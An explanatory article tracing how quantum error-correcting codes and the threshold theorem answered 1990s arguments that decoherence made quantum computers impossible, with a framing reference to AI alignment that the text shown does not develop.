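# Quantum error correction and the threshold theorem: how the decoherence argument against quantum computers was answered, and what that shows about AI alignment

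## Qubits, noise and how ordinary computers cope with errors

Quantum error correction is a set of techniques for protecting the information in a quantum computer against noise. A quantum computer calculates with the states of very small physical systems, such as single atoms or electrons, and these states are easily damaged. In 1994 and 1995 several physicists, including Rolf Landauer and William Unruh, argued that noise would ruin any long quantum computation. Over the next few years researchers answered them with error-correcting codes, circuits that tolerate their own faults, and the threshold theorem. The theorem proves that a quantum computation can run for any length of time if the error rate of its parts is below a fixed value and the errors meet certain assumptions. Many people had thought that noise made long quantum computations impossible in principle, so the answer to that argument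 is relevant to other claims that people could never reach some goal, however skilled they became. One such claim is that nobody can align AI, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers or users intend.

### Qubits, gates and measurement

A bit has one of two values, 0 or 1. A qubit is a physical system with two levels, such as the spin of an electron, and its state can be any weighted combination of the two values. Physicists write it as

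a|0⟩ + b|1⟩

where a and b are complex numbers whose squared sizes add up to 1. They call such a combination a superposition. Measuring the qubit does not reveal a and b. The measurement gives 0 with probability |a|² or 1 with probability |b|², and it leaves the qubit in whichever state came out. A second measurement gives the same answer again, and the original weights are gone.

The probabilities are only part of the state. Take the two superpositions (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Each gives 0 or 1 with even odds, and they differ only in the sign between the two terms. That sign is an example of a phase, the relation between the weights that a direct measurement misses. A gate, which is an elementary operation on one or two qubits, can bring it into view. The Hadamard gate does this:

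(|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 → |0⟩
(|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 → |1⟩

After the gate, a measurement distinguishes the two states with certainty. In the second line, the minus sign makes the contributions to |0⟩ cancel. Quantum algorithms depend on steering the phases so that contributions to wrong answers cancel in this way and contributions to right answers add up. If the computer loses its phases, these cancellations fail and its output is random.

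Gates on two qubits can entangle them. The controlled-NOT gate flips the second qubit only if the first is 1. If the first qubit starts in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and the second in |0⟩, the gate produces (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2. Neither qubit now has a state of its own. Each gives a random result when measured, yet the two results always agree. Because of entanglement, a full description of many qubits needs a separate weight for every possible string of 0s and 1s. For 100 qubits that is 2¹⁰⁰ weights, or about 10³⁰, which is more than any ordinary computer could store. The physicist John Preskill (2025) gives this figure in *Battling Decoherence*, an essay from about 1999 that *Physics Today* has reissued.

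### What noise does to a qubit

Suppose a stray particle bounces off a qubit and leaves in a state that depends on whether the qubit was 0 or 1. The two are now entangled:

a|0⟩|E₀⟩ + b|1⟩|E₁⟩

Here E₀ and E₁ are the two states in which the particle may fly off. If they are fully distinguishable, the particle carries away a record of the qubit's value, and the qubit behaves as if someone had measured it, even if nobody reads the record. The odds of 0 and 1 stay the same, but no experiment on the qubit alone can detect the phase any more, and the Hadamard gate in the example above now gives 0 or 1 at random. This loss of phase through uncontrolled contact with the surroundings is called decoherence. It happens very fast in large systems, which according to Preskill is why nobody sees an everyday object in a superposition.

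Most of what follows involves two basic errors. A bit flip exchanges 0 and 1 and turns a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|1⟩ + b|0⟩. A phase flip reverses the sign and gives a|0⟩ − b|1⟩. Complete decoherence has the same effect on a qubit as a phase flip that happens with probability one half. Ordinary bits have no phase to flip, but in a qubit a phase flip does as much harm as a bit flip. In the Hadamard example, it swaps the two input states, so the final answer changes from 0 to 1.

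Errors can also be partial. A badly tuned laser pulse may rotate a qubit slightly too far, changing a and b by a small amount. The result is still a valid qubit state, so nothing about it shows that an error occurred. Designers of ordinary electronics once faced much the same problem.

### How digital machines stay reliable

*The Digital Abstraction* (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2017), a set of notes for a computer-design course, illustrates the difficulty with a picture stored as voltages. Black is 0 volts, white is 1 volt, and greys are in between. The picture passes through a chain of circuits that should copy or invert it, but each circuit introduces a small error. A slightly wrong voltage is also the correct voltage for a slightly different grey, so later circuits cannot detect the error. The errors accumulate, and a longer chain gives a blurrier picture.

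Digital circuits keep noise from accumulating by treating a range of voltages as the same value. Suppose a circuit must read anything below 0.3 volts as 0 and anything above 0.7 volts as 1, but must output less than 0.1 or more than 0.9. A 0 that leaves one circuit at 0.08 volts and picks up 0.15 volts of noise on the wire arrives at 0.23. The next circuit still reads it as 0 and sends it on below 0.1. Every later circuit removes noise in the same way, so the chain can be as long as anyone likes. Engineers call this signal restoration. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann called it the characteristic virtue of digital machines. He pointed out that as long as every component stays within its tolerance, the product of two ten-digit numbers comes out exactly right, although no component is exact. In the analog machines of his day,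 which represented numbers by currents or by the angles of rotating disks, the best mechanical parts were accurate to about one part in 10,000 or 100,000 at each step.

Restoration deals with small disturbances. It does nothing about a large one that pushes a voltage all the way from 0 to 1, and von Neumann noted that a computer may run through a billion steps in which a single such error can spoil the whole result. The remedy here is redundancy. Store a bit three times and, when reading it, take the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the vote fails when exactly two copies are wrong, with probability 3p²(1 − p), or when all three are, with probability p³. The sum is

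3p² − 2p³

For p = 0.01 this comes to about 0.0003, so keeping three copies makes an error more than thirty times less likely. The gain shrinks as p grows and disappears at p = 0.5, where the majority is also wrong half the time. The calculation assumes that the copies flip independently. If a power surge flips all three at once, the vote gives the wrong answer.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

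The calculation above assumes a perfect vote-counter, but in a real machine the counter is a component that can fail like any other. In his 1952 lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, published in 1956, von Neumann asked whether a machine could be reliable if every part, including the parts that correct errors, had some probability ε of failing at each operation.

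He first worked out what happens without correction. If a memory cell goes wrong with probability ε per cycle, its chance of being right drifts towards one half, and the excess over one half is multiplied by 1 − 2ε each cycle. With ε = 0.01, a bit that starts out correct has only about a 57 per cent chance of being correct after 100 cycles, so the memory holds almost no information by then.

Now let three copies of a signal, each wrong with probability η, enter a majority gate that itself fails with probability ε. The output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate fails. The new error probability is therefore

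η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Voting can be repeated over many rounds, with each vote taking three independent outputs from the round before. Suppose the signals start out wrong 10 per cent of the time. If the gates fail 1 per cent of the time, successive rounds reduce the signal error rate to 3.7, then 1.4, then 1.1 per cent, and it settles just above the gate failure rate. If the gates fail 20 per cent of the time, the signal error rate rises to 22, then 27, then 31 per cent, and continues towards 50. Von Neumann found that voting holds errors at a steady level indefinitely if the gate failure rate, ε, is below 1/6, but adds more errors than it removes if ε is above 1/6.

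A working computer needs more than this, because it has to calculate as well as vote. In a calculating step, the three inputs of a gate can correctly differ, so they do not protect one another, and an error on any of them may pass through. Von Neumann therefore followed each round of calculation with corrections, and found that the combination keeps errors bounded only if ε is below 0.0073, a much stricter condition. His scheme was also wildly impractical, because it tripled the number of parts for every further step in the chain of operations. A chain of 160 steps needed about 10⁷⁶ times as many parts, a factor roughly equal to the number of electrons in the universe by the estimate he used.

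His second design, multiplexing, needed less hardware. It replaces each wire with a bundle of N wires carrying the same message. The bundle means yes if at least 93 per cent of its wires are on and no if at most 7 per cent are on; anything in between counts as a malfunction. A stage he called a restoring organ follows each calculating stage and corrects the bundle, much as signal restoration corrects a voltage. In its simplest form, it shuffles the wires at random and feeds them in threes to majority gates, which reduce an error rate of 10 per cent to about 2.8 per cent, plus any errors the gates add. The shuffling keeps errors on neighbouring wires from travelling together. Von Neumann warned that a machine could otherwise, in effect, store its mistakes and perpetuate them.

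For a version that he built from gates with two inputs, the limit was ε = 0.0107. At or above that rate the risk of malfunction stays above some fixed value, however thick the bundles. Below it, thicker bundles make failure as rare as anyone wants, and the improvement is steep. For ε = 0.005 he estimated these chances of malfunction per operation:

| Wires in a bundle | Probability of malfunction |
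|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.027 |
| 5,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 20,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

To run for eight hours between errors, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. Von Neumann judged this impractical with the components of his time, and engineers never had to build it because transistors turned out to be reliable enough without it. But he had found that, in principle, unreliable parts can make a reliable machine of any size if the parts are good enough, and how good they must be does not depend on how long the machine has to run.

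The exact limit depends on the kind of gate and the design. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise for Reliable Computation by Formulas* (Evans and Pippenger, 1998) shows that when gates have two inputs and each output feeds only one further gate, reliable computation is possible below an error rate of about 0.0886 and impossible above it. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) extends von Neumann's analysis to majority gates with any number of inputs and again finds a threshold. Von Neumann was less worried about the number than about his assumption that every part fails with the same constant probability, whatever its inputs and whatever has happened before, which he called unrealistic.

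### Why nobody can copy an unknown qubit

All of these methods copy the data and then read the copies. Neither step carries over to qubits in any obvious way. Reading a qubit means measuring it, which destroys the weights a and b, and the no-cloning theorem rules out copying an unknown qubit state.

Suppose a machine could copy any qubit onto a blank one. It would have to copy |0⟩ and |1⟩ correctly:

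|0⟩|blank⟩ → |0⟩|0⟩
|1⟩|blank⟩ → |1⟩|1⟩

Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that a process acts on each term of a superposition separately and leaves the weights alone. So the two lines above already fix what the machine does to a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. It produces

a|00⟩ + b|11⟩

A true copy would be two separate qubits, each in the original state:

(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩)(a|0⟩ + b|1⟩) = a²|00⟩ + ab|01⟩ + ab|10⟩ + b²|11⟩

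The two results agree only if ab = 0, meaning the qubit was plainly 0 or 1 from the start. Therefore, no machine can copy every state. William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek published this argument in *A single quantum cannot be cloned* (1982), and Dennis Dieks independently published his own proof the same year. The result is older, though, as the title of *Twelve years before the quantum no-cloning theorem* (2017) indicates.

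The no-cloning theorem forbids only the perfect copying of an unknown state. Someone who knows a and b can prepare as many qubits as they like in the state a|0⟩ + b|1⟩. A machine can also make perfect copies if the original is certain to be one of a set of orthogonal states, meaning states that a single measurement can tell apart with certainty. Wootters and Zurek (2025), in *The no-cloning theorem*, add that the machine must be built for that set, so one that copies |0⟩ and |1⟩ fails on (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Ordinary bits are always 0 or 1, which is why computers can copy files without trouble. Imperfect copies are also possible, and theorists have worked out how good they can be.

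Preskill points out another gap, which is that two controlled-NOT gates can turn a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ into a|000⟩ + b|111⟩. The result is a single entangled state of three qubits, and none of the three holds a copy of the original, even though the state resembles a bit stored three times. Shor's nine-qubit code of 1995 builds on this state.

Before 1995, the no-cloning theorem seemed to rule out the standard remedies for errors, as the mathematician Peter Shor recalls in *The Early Days of Quantum Computation* (2022). One remedy is to save the state of a calculation now and then, so that it can restart from there after a fault, but saving the state means copying it. Another is repair by majority, but turning four good copies and one bad one into five good ones also creates a new copy of an unknown state.

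The question became urgent in April 1994, when Shor gave quantum computers a use by finding a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. Widely used encryption depends on factoring being hard. But factoring numbers of the size used in cryptography would take roughly a billion steps, and without error correction each step would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion, which experimental physicists considered impossible.

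## The argument that noise makes quantum computers impossible

No laboratory in 1994 could control a quantum system to one part in a billion, but laboratories improve. The objection looked more serious than that because quantum mechanics itself seemed to rule out every known way of living with worse equipment. Physicists raised the difficulties piecemeal, in papers and at conferences. Put together, they make this argument:

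1. A qubit can go wrong by any amount, however small, and small errors add up over a computation.
2. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a quantum computer cannot keep spare copies of its data.
3. Checking a state for errors means measuring it, and measurement destroys the superposition.
4. Any apparatus that corrects errors consists of noisy parts, so it adds errors of its own.
5. A quantum computer must therefore run without correction, and a computation of N steps needs each step to be accurate to about one part in N.
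6. No real device is that accurate when N is large enough to be useful.

The no-cloning theorem and the effect of measurement follow from quantum mechanics, so better engineering cannot remove them. The claim about real devices, however, is a judgement about hardware. If engineers could keep reducing errors indefinitely, a quantum computer could run for as long as anyone liked without correction, and the argument would show only that long computations need very good parts. To establish impossibility in principle, the argument needs a law that keeps the error rate above some fixed value ε, in which case no uncorrected computation could run much longer than 1/ε steps.

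Preskill's *Reliable Quantum Computers* (1997), based on a talk given in December 1996, gave four reasons why physicists were still pessimistic in the middle of 1995. Three are in the list above: small errors accumulate, measurement can damage the data, and copying is impossible. The fourth was that the well-developed theory of error correction for ordinary data gave no obvious way to deal with phase errors, which do not occur in ordinary data. Preskill then discussed noise in the correcting apparatus as a further problem for anyone who already had a code.

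### Where the figure of 1/N comes from

Suppose each step has a probability p of a fault that ruins the result. The chance that all N steps go well is

(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−Np)

With p = 1/N, the chance of a run without errors is about 37 per cent. That is good enough for a problem like factoring, where anyone can check the answer by multiplying and run the program again if it is wrong. With p = 10/N, the chance is about 0.005 per cent. So the error rate has to be near 1/N or below it, and a small shortfall in accuracy greatly reduces the chance of an error-free run.

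Gradual errors accumulate slightly differently. If each gate shifts the weights a and b by a small amount δ, a measurement after one gate gives the wrong result with a probability of about δ², because probabilities are the squares of weights. Shifts in random directions partly cancel, so after N gates the total shift is about √N × δ and the probability of a wrong result is about Nδ². If the shifts all go in the same direction, as with a laser that is always slightly too strong, the total is Nδ and the probability grows as N²δ².

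Over a billion gates with δ equal to one millionth, random shifts would spoil the result about once in a thousand runs, while shifts in a constant direction would ruin the state after about a million gates. The computation would survive constant shifts only if δ itself were below one part in a billion. According to Preskill's *Quantum Computing: Pro and Con* (1997), Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, pressed this point about systematic errors at the December 1996 conference.

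### Landauer and the missing restoration

Landauer was known for showing in 1961 that a computer must give off a minimum amount of heat whenever it discards information. His objection to quantum computing came from the same work, and he had worked out most of it before Shor found the factoring algorithm.

In *Can We Switch by Control of Quantum Mechanical Transmission?* (1989), Landauer criticised several designs for computer switches that relied on the interference of electron waves. An ordinary switch is like a door that opens fully if pushed hard enough, and the exact force does not matter. The proposed switches would carry current well only for particular input signals and device dimensions, so a computer made from them would need near-perfect parts and signals throughout.

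He then turned to proposals for computing without any loss of energy. Real machinery is imperfect, so it has to keep restoring its signals to their intended values, as ordinary digital circuits do. Landauer argued that this restoration always produces heat, because it turns many slightly different signals into one standard signal. The laws of mechanics never let different starting states of an isolated system merge into one, so the differences between the signals must end up as disorder in the surroundings.

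A quantum computer seems to need both contact with its surroundings, to restore its signals, and isolation from them, to preserve its phases. A qubit also has no obvious standard value to be restored to, because every combination of 0 and 1 is a legitimate state. A circuit that pushed every qubit to the nearer of 0 and 1 would erase the weights a and b. In this respect a quantum computer resembles the analog machines that digital electronics replaced.

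Landauer also thought that a quantum computation might run backwards. In the 1980s the physicist Richard Feynman had designed a quantum computer that needed no outside clock. Its state would travel through the steps of a program as an electron wave travels along a row of atoms in a crystal. Landauer (1991), in *Information Is Physical*, pointed out that if the row is slightly irregular, each irregularity reflects a little of the wave. The reflections combine, and the part that gets through shrinks exponentially with distance. If half the wave survived 1,000 steps, only about a thousandth would survive 10,000. Landauer expected similar trouble in a computer whose energy depended even slightly on its pattern of 0s and 1s.

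Physicists call this effect localization. Electrons can escape it through collisions that disturb their phases, because the reflections then stop reinforcing one another. A quantum computer cannot use that remedy, since the same disturbances would destroy the computation. But the difficulty applies most directly to Feynman's design. In Paul Benioff's design, an external control drives each step. An imperfection there could leave part of the state behind and send it the wrong way, but Landauer said it was not yet clear whether the damage would be as bad. The laser-driven gates that experimenters adopted after 1994 also get their timing from outside, so imperfections mainly make the gates inaccurate.

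By late 1994 Landauer was making his case to audiences excited by Shor's result. *Quantum Bits* (Peterson, 1995), a report for *Science News*, describes a workshop in Dallas where he called this enthusiasm the "Oxford flu", after the university of the quantum-computing pioneer David Deutsch. Landauer argued that digital computers succeed because their 0 and 1 states are stable. He said a quantum computation has no such stability, so defects and the vibration of atoms would swamp it.

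In *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding* (1994), Landauer criticized the method of quantum computing's advocates, and his criticism was largely fair at the time. They had written down a Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression that determines how a system changes over time, and shown that a system with exactly that Hamiltonian would compute. They had not described an apparatus or asked what would happen if the real Hamiltonian differed slightly from the ideal one.

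His questions continued after quantum codes arrived in 1995. At the 1996 conference, Preskill reports, he kept asking how a code could stop a gate from making small errors when nothing in the code or the device indicates which gate the programmer wanted. If a gate turns an encoded qubit slightly too far, the result may still be a valid encoded state, but the wrong one, and a check for invalid states would miss it. Isolating the computer would not help, because an inaccurate gate causes this error even in a computer with no contact with its surroundings.

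### Unruh's calculation

Landauer gave general reasons to expect trouble but few numbers. William Unruh, a physicist at the University of British Columbia, tried to calculate how soon it would occur. He submitted *Maintaining coherence in Quantum Computers* (1994) on 9 June, less than two months after Shor's discovery. It deals with L memory qubits in weak, unavoidable contact with their surroundings.

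His main formula is easiest to follow with a single qubit in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. As before, the surroundings end up in state E₀ or E₁ depending on whether the qubit is 0 or 1. Let J measure how similar those two states are. If J = 1 they are identical and the surroundings hold no record of the qubit. If J = 0 they are fully distinguishable and the phase is gone. A Hadamard gate followed by a measurement then gives the right answer with probability (1 + J)/2, which runs from certainty down to a coin toss. If L qubits lose their phases independently, the chance that all of them are still right is

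((1 + J)/2)ᴸ ≈ e^(−L(1−J)/2)

where the approximation holds for J close to 1. The expression on the right is Unruh's estimate of the probability that the memory stays coherent.

If 1 − J = 0.01, each qubit alone has a 99.5 per cent chance of staying coherent. A memory of 1,000 qubits then stays coherent about once in 150 attempts, and a memory of 5,000 qubits about once in 70 billion. Unruh considered rerunning the program until it works, but found that the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of qubits. Shor's algorithm was exciting because it avoided the exponential growth in running time that makes factoring hard for ordinary computers, and repetition would bring that growth back.

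Peterson mentions a related suggestion from the same period, to run the calculation on many quantum computers and take the most common answer. That works if each machine is right reasonably often. When only one run in 70 billion stays coherent, wrong answers will far outnumber the right one.

Unruh next asked how J changes with time, and found that the answer depends on the temperature T of the surroundings. The dividing line is the thermal time

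ħ/kT

where ħ and k are two constants of nature, Planck's constant divided by 2π and Boltzmann's constant. Up to the thermal time, coherence falls off only logarithmically, so that each doubling of the time adds roughly the same small loss. After it, random thermal disturbances dominate and the loss grows in proportion to time. Unruh concluded that a quantum calculation ought to finish within the thermal time. If it ran for longer, its contact with the surroundings would have to be much weaker still.

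The preprint gives the thermal time at a temperature of 1 kelvin as roughly 10⁻⁹ seconds, but its formula actually gives about 7.6 × 10⁻¹² seconds, which is more than a hundred times shorter. The error does not affect the argument, because no useful calculation would fit into either time. An ion-trap gate of the mid-1990s took about a tenth of a millisecond, some 13 million times the corrected thermal time. Cooling lengthens the thermal time, but the surroundings would have to be colder than a ten-millionth of a kelvin for it to last as long as even one such gate.

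In practice, the loss grows steadily with time. In a calculation with L qubits and N steps, there are about L × N chances for the surroundings to ruin the result, so the loss per qubit per step has to be around 1/(L × N) or smaller. This is stricter than the 1/N rule because qubits decay even when no operation is acting on them.

People who wanted quantum computers to succeed were getting similar results. *Quantum Computers, Factoring, and Decoherence* (1995), which Shor wrote with Isaac Chuang, Raymond Laflamme and Wojciech Zurek, derived an upper limit on the size of the numbers a quantum computer can factor from the decoherence it suffers at each step. *Quantum Computers and Dissipation* (1996), written at Oxford, extended the analysis to disturbances that can affect several neighbouring qubits together. It concluded that the factoring algorithm would need modification before anyone could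 regard it as efficient and realistic.

### Haroche and Raimond's estimate

In August 1996 the Paris experimental physicists Serge Haroche and Jean-Michel Raimond published the most detailed case based on actual laboratory equipment, *Quantum Computing: Dream or Nightmare?* They compared the relaxation time, which is how long a single qubit lasts before contact with its surroundings spoils it, with the gate time, which is how long one operation takes. The ratio of the two, which they called R, is roughly the number of operations a qubit can undergo before it fails. Since a failure in any qubit at any moment can ruin the result, they argued that R must be about as large as the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates.

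They began with a task they called absurdly modest, factoring a four-bit number such as 15. By their count, this takes about 20,000 gates on 20 qubits, so R must be about 400,000, which they considered very optimistic for the best systems then available. The required R grows at least as fast as the cube of the number's length. A 400-bit number is a hundred times longer, so R must be at least a million times larger, or 4 × 10¹¹. With a gate time of a tenth of a millisecond, as in the ion trap of David Wineland's group in Boulder, Colorado, each qubit would have to last about a year.

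Haroche and Raimond expected optimists to reply that computers have always improved, from Pascal's calculating machine of the seventeenth century to the Pentium processor. They answered that nobody can improve the two times separately. A gate needs a strong interaction between qubits, and whatever provides that interaction also adds noise.

In the ion trap, a laser moves an ion between two long-lived states through a short-lived excited level, where the ion should never end up. A stronger laser makes the gate faster, but it also makes the ion more likely to end up in the excited level. The ion then soon decays by emitting a photon, which destroys the phase. So beyond a certain point, shortening the gate time also shortens the relaxation time.

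Haroche and Raimond therefore estimated that, whatever the laser power, R for such a gate could not go much above 3 million. This is roughly the inverse cube of the fine-structure constant, which is about 1/137 and sets the strength of electromagnetic forces. They concluded that without correction for decoherence, an optical quantum computer could at most factor a four-bit number. By their own cubic rule, the limit would be about seven bits, still too few to matter for cryptography.

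Martin Plenio and Peter Knight had noticed the same link between the two times some months earlier. In *Realistic lower bounds for the factorization time of large numbers* (1995), they showed that this link makes factoring time grow much faster with the size of the number than people had expected.

This is the closest any critic came to the error floor that an argument of principle requires, because a constant of nature sets the limit and better engineering of the same gate cannot remove it. But it covers only gates that use one common type of optical transition. Preskill, who put the corresponding error rate at about one in a million per gate, accepted the reasoning but suggested that experimenters might evade the limit by placing the ions in small cavities designed to suppress the unwanted transitions. He said it would be very interesting to find general limits that applied to other hardware.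 He cited only one general limit, which Braginsky, Khalili and Sazhin had derived in 1995 from the fluctuations of the electromagnetic field in empty space, and described it as very weak.

Haroche and Raimond also considered the objection that superconducting metals are large quantum systems and decoherence does not destroy them, so a quantum computer need not be so fragile. They replied that all the particles in a superconductor share a single quantum state, which carries no information. By contrast, a register of 1,000 qubits could be in a superposition of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰⁰) states, and the phases between all of them would have to survive millions of operations.

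By then the first quantum error-correcting codes had appeared, and the two physicists knew about them, calling them "watchdog" schemes. Such a scheme stores a 0 or a 1 in an entangled state of three or more qubits and uses a detector to find errors so that the operator can reverse them. The physicists objected that nobody had yet prepared such states, that any detector less than 100 per cent efficient would sometimes miss an error and allow coherence to be lost, and that the extra operations needed for correction would introduce errors of their own. They expected error correction to become exceedingly difficult beyond a few gates. By Preskill's account, Haroche added in December 1996 that codes need many more qubits and gates, and that every extra part is another opportunity for error.

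All of that was true, but correction can still work if it removes errors faster than it adds them. Whether it does depends on the error rates, as it did with von Neumann's faulty voting gates. Haroche and Raimond gave careful figures for a computer without correction but none for a computer with it, so their rejection of the codes rested on a judgement that correction would add errors faster than it removed them.

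### How much the critics claimed

None of the three published arguments says that the laws of physics forbid quantum computers.

Unruh made the most limited claim, that for a given number of qubits and running time, the qubits must interact with their surroundings more weakly than a certain limit. He described this limit as weak. His result does not set a minimum strength for the interaction, so it cannot by itself rule out a long computation.

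Landauer was more pessimistic, but he worded his doubts carefully. In 1991 he wrote that coherent quantum computation "may be unachievable in practice", and added that it might not even be desirable. According to an article in *Physics Today*, he later proposed that papers on quantum computing carry a disclaimer saying that the scheme "probably will not work". That is a fairly confident prediction of failure, but it is far from a proof.

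He also had reason to distrust quick arguments about physical limits. Landauer's 1994 paper is largely a history of such arguments going wrong, including his own. In the 1950s, physicists commonly assumed that every logical step in a computer must dissipate a minimum amount of energy. Landauer showed that the unavoidable dissipation comes from discarding information, and he assumed that computers have to discard it. His colleague Charles Bennett then found that they do not. Landauer admitted that when Bennett first explained this to him in 1971, he neither understood nor believed it, and that he took some months to accept it.

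Haroche and Raimond used the strongest language, writing that large-scale quantum calculation "will remain an impossible dream for the foreseeable future". The words "for the foreseeable future" make this a forecast. They also made an exception for unforeseen new physics, and their limit of a four-bit number applied only to a machine without error correction. Even so, a reader could easily have remembered the word "impossible" without the conditions.

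Many people at the time took the argument to mean that quantum computers were impossible, or nearly so. Shor recalls that Landauer raised the lack of fault tolerance at a Santa Fe Institute conference in May 1994, within weeks of the factoring algorithm, and that it became the one big objection to quantum computing. In Shor's account, experimental physicists considered the task "absolutely impossible" because of the accuracy it required. Strictly, that was a judgment about accuracy, but anyone who also believed that errors could not be corrected had to conclude that quantum computers were impossible too. In December 1996, Preskill still thought it worth asking whether a useful quantum computer was merely difficult to build or "actually *impossible*", and whether fundamental principles prevented it.

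Cautious claims came to sound like a law of nature because a proven result, the no-cloning theorem, appeared in the same discussions as estimates of laser noise and relaxation times. The weak point was the step from the theorem to the conclusion that a quantum computer must run without error correction. The theorem rules out correction methods that copy the data, and the effect of measurement rules out methods that read the data, but nobody had shown that every possible method must do one or the other.

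Peterson reported in January 1995 that André Berthiaume, Deutsch and their colleagues were already working on a purely quantum form of error correction, which used redundancy but did not depend on measuring the intermediate results of the computation. The method was so inefficient that it removed nearly all of a quantum computer's advantage over an ordinary one, and nobody knew how to build it.

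## Quantum error-correcting codes

A quantum error-correcting code stores the state of one qubit in an entangled state of several. The stored qubit is the logical qubit, and the hardware elements that hold it are physical qubits. With a suitable code, an operator can find out which error has occurred without copying the stored state or learning anything about it. Such codes appeared in 1995 and 1996. They showed that errors can be corrected despite the no-cloning theorem and the effect of measurement, and that small errors need not accumulate.

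### Two schemes that fell short

Ten years earlier, the physicist Asher Peres had published a way to store a bit in three qubits and repair a bit flip in any one of them. Shor recalls that Peres wanted to do ordinary computation with quantum components, so he could ignore phase flips, and his code does not protect against them.

Deutsch presented a more ambitious idea in 1993 and outlined it with Berthiaume and Richard Jozsa in 1994. Barenco, Berthiaume and colleagues published the full account two years later in *Stabilisation of Quantum Computations by Symmetrisation*. They proposed running R identical quantum computers side by side. This requires no cloning because every machine starts from the same known input and runs the same program. If nothing goes wrong, all the machines are in the same state, and exchanging any two of them changes nothing. A measurement can test for that symmetry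 without revealing the common state.

Take two qubits that should both be in |0⟩, and let the first drift slightly towards |1⟩. To a good approximation, their joint state is

|00⟩ + δ|10⟩

where δ is small. A successful symmetry test keeps only the part that stays the same when the qubits change places:

|00⟩ + (δ/2)(|01⟩ + |10⟩)

Before the test, the first qubit was wrong with probability δ² and the second was never wrong. Afterwards, each is wrong with probability δ²/4. The total has halved, but the second qubit now has some of the error. With R machines, the error falls by a factor of R.

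The symmetry test uses extra computers less effectively than majority voting among R ordinary computers, which reduces the error exponentially as R grows. *Against Quantum Noise* (1999) explains that the symmetry test does worse because many symmetric states are not sets of identical copies. For example, the state (|01⟩ + |10⟩)/√2 passes the test, although two error-free machines could never be in it.

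A reduction by a factor of R would still be enough if R could grow in step with the length of the computation. But Barenco and colleagues found that more machines need more frequent tests. Beyond a certain number of machines, a whole test would have to finish in less time than a single gate takes. Their network also needs R(R − 1)/2 extra qubits to control the exchanges, or nearly half a million for 1,000 machines.

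### The three-qubit code

Peres's code is the simplest example of how to detect an error without reading the data. It stores a|0⟩ + b|1⟩ in the entangled state described earlier, which two controlled-NOT gates produce:

a|000⟩ + b|111⟩

The three qubits share a single pair of amplitudes, a and b, and measuring any one of them turns the whole state into |000⟩ or |111⟩, so they are not clones.

Suppose noise flips the second qubit, giving a|010⟩ + b|101⟩. Measuring each qubit separately would show which one flipped but destroy the superposition. To locate the flip, an operator only needs to know whether the first and second qubits agree and whether the second and third agree.

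To make the first comparison, the operator prepares an ancilla, an extra qubit in a known state, here |0⟩. A controlled-NOT gate from the first data qubit flips the ancilla if that qubit is 1, and another from the second data qubit does the same. If the two data qubits agree, the ancilla flips either twice or not at all and ends in 0; if they differ, it flips once and ends in 1. The operator then measures only the ancilla. A second ancilla compares the second and third qubits in the same way.

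| Error | State | First and second differ? | Second and third differ? | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | a\|000⟩ + b\|111⟩ | 0 | 0 | None |
| Flip of first qubit | a\|100⟩ + b\|011⟩ | 1 | 0 | Flip first |
| Flip of second qubit | a\|010⟩ + b\|101⟩ | 1 | 1 | Flip second |
| Flip of third qubit | a\|001⟩ + b\|110⟩ | 0 | 1 | Flip third |

Physicists call the pair of results the syndrome. In every row, both terms of the superposition give the same syndrome, so the ancillas do not become entangled with the data, and measuring them reveals nothing about a and b. Physics' *Landmarks—Correcting Quantum Computer Errors* (2016) gives the example of two electron spins, in which one measurement can show whether they point the same way without showing which way either one points.

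The code fails if two or more qubits flip. If the first and second flip, the state becomes a|110⟩ + b|001⟩, which has the same syndrome as a flip of the third. The correction step then flips the third qubit and produces a|111⟩ + b|000⟩, which swaps the stored 0 and 1. If each qubit flips independently with probability p, the code fails with probability 3p² − 2p³, the same as for three copies of an ordinary bit.

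Phase flips are the larger problem because the code cannot detect them. A phase flip on any of the three qubits produces a|000⟩ − b|111⟩, which is a phase flip of the logical qubit. All three qubits still match, so the syndrome is unchanged. Shor points out that the code makes phase errors three times as likely as they would be on a single unprotected qubit, since any of the three qubits can cause one.

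### Shor's nine-qubit code

Shor's way around this was to use the Hadamard gate, which exchanges the roles of the two errors. Write |+⟩ for (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |−⟩ for (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. A phase flip turns |+⟩ into |−⟩ and |−⟩ into |+⟩, just as a bit flip exchanges |0⟩ and |1⟩. So applying a Hadamard gate to each qubit of the three-qubit code gives a code against phase flips:

a|+++⟩ + b|−−−⟩

To find a phase flip, the operator applies Hadamard gates again, makes the same two comparisons, and then reverses the Hadamard gates. This code has the opposite weakness, because a bit flip on any qubit damages the stored state undetected.

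Shor combined the two codes by putting one inside the other. He first encoded a qubit in the phase-flip code and then encoded each of the resulting three qubits in the bit-flip code. That takes nine physical qubits in three groups of three. The encoded 0 and 1 are

|0_L⟩ = (|000⟩ + |111⟩)(|000⟩ + |111⟩)(|000⟩ + |111⟩)/√8
|1_L⟩ = (|000⟩ − |111⟩)(|000⟩ − |111⟩)(|000⟩ − |111⟩)/√8

A bit flip makes one qubit differ from the other two in its group, and two comparisons within the group locate it. A phase flip changes the sign inside one group, so that group no longer matches the other two. Reversing the sign of any one qubit in the group corrects the error, whichever of the three had the phase flip.

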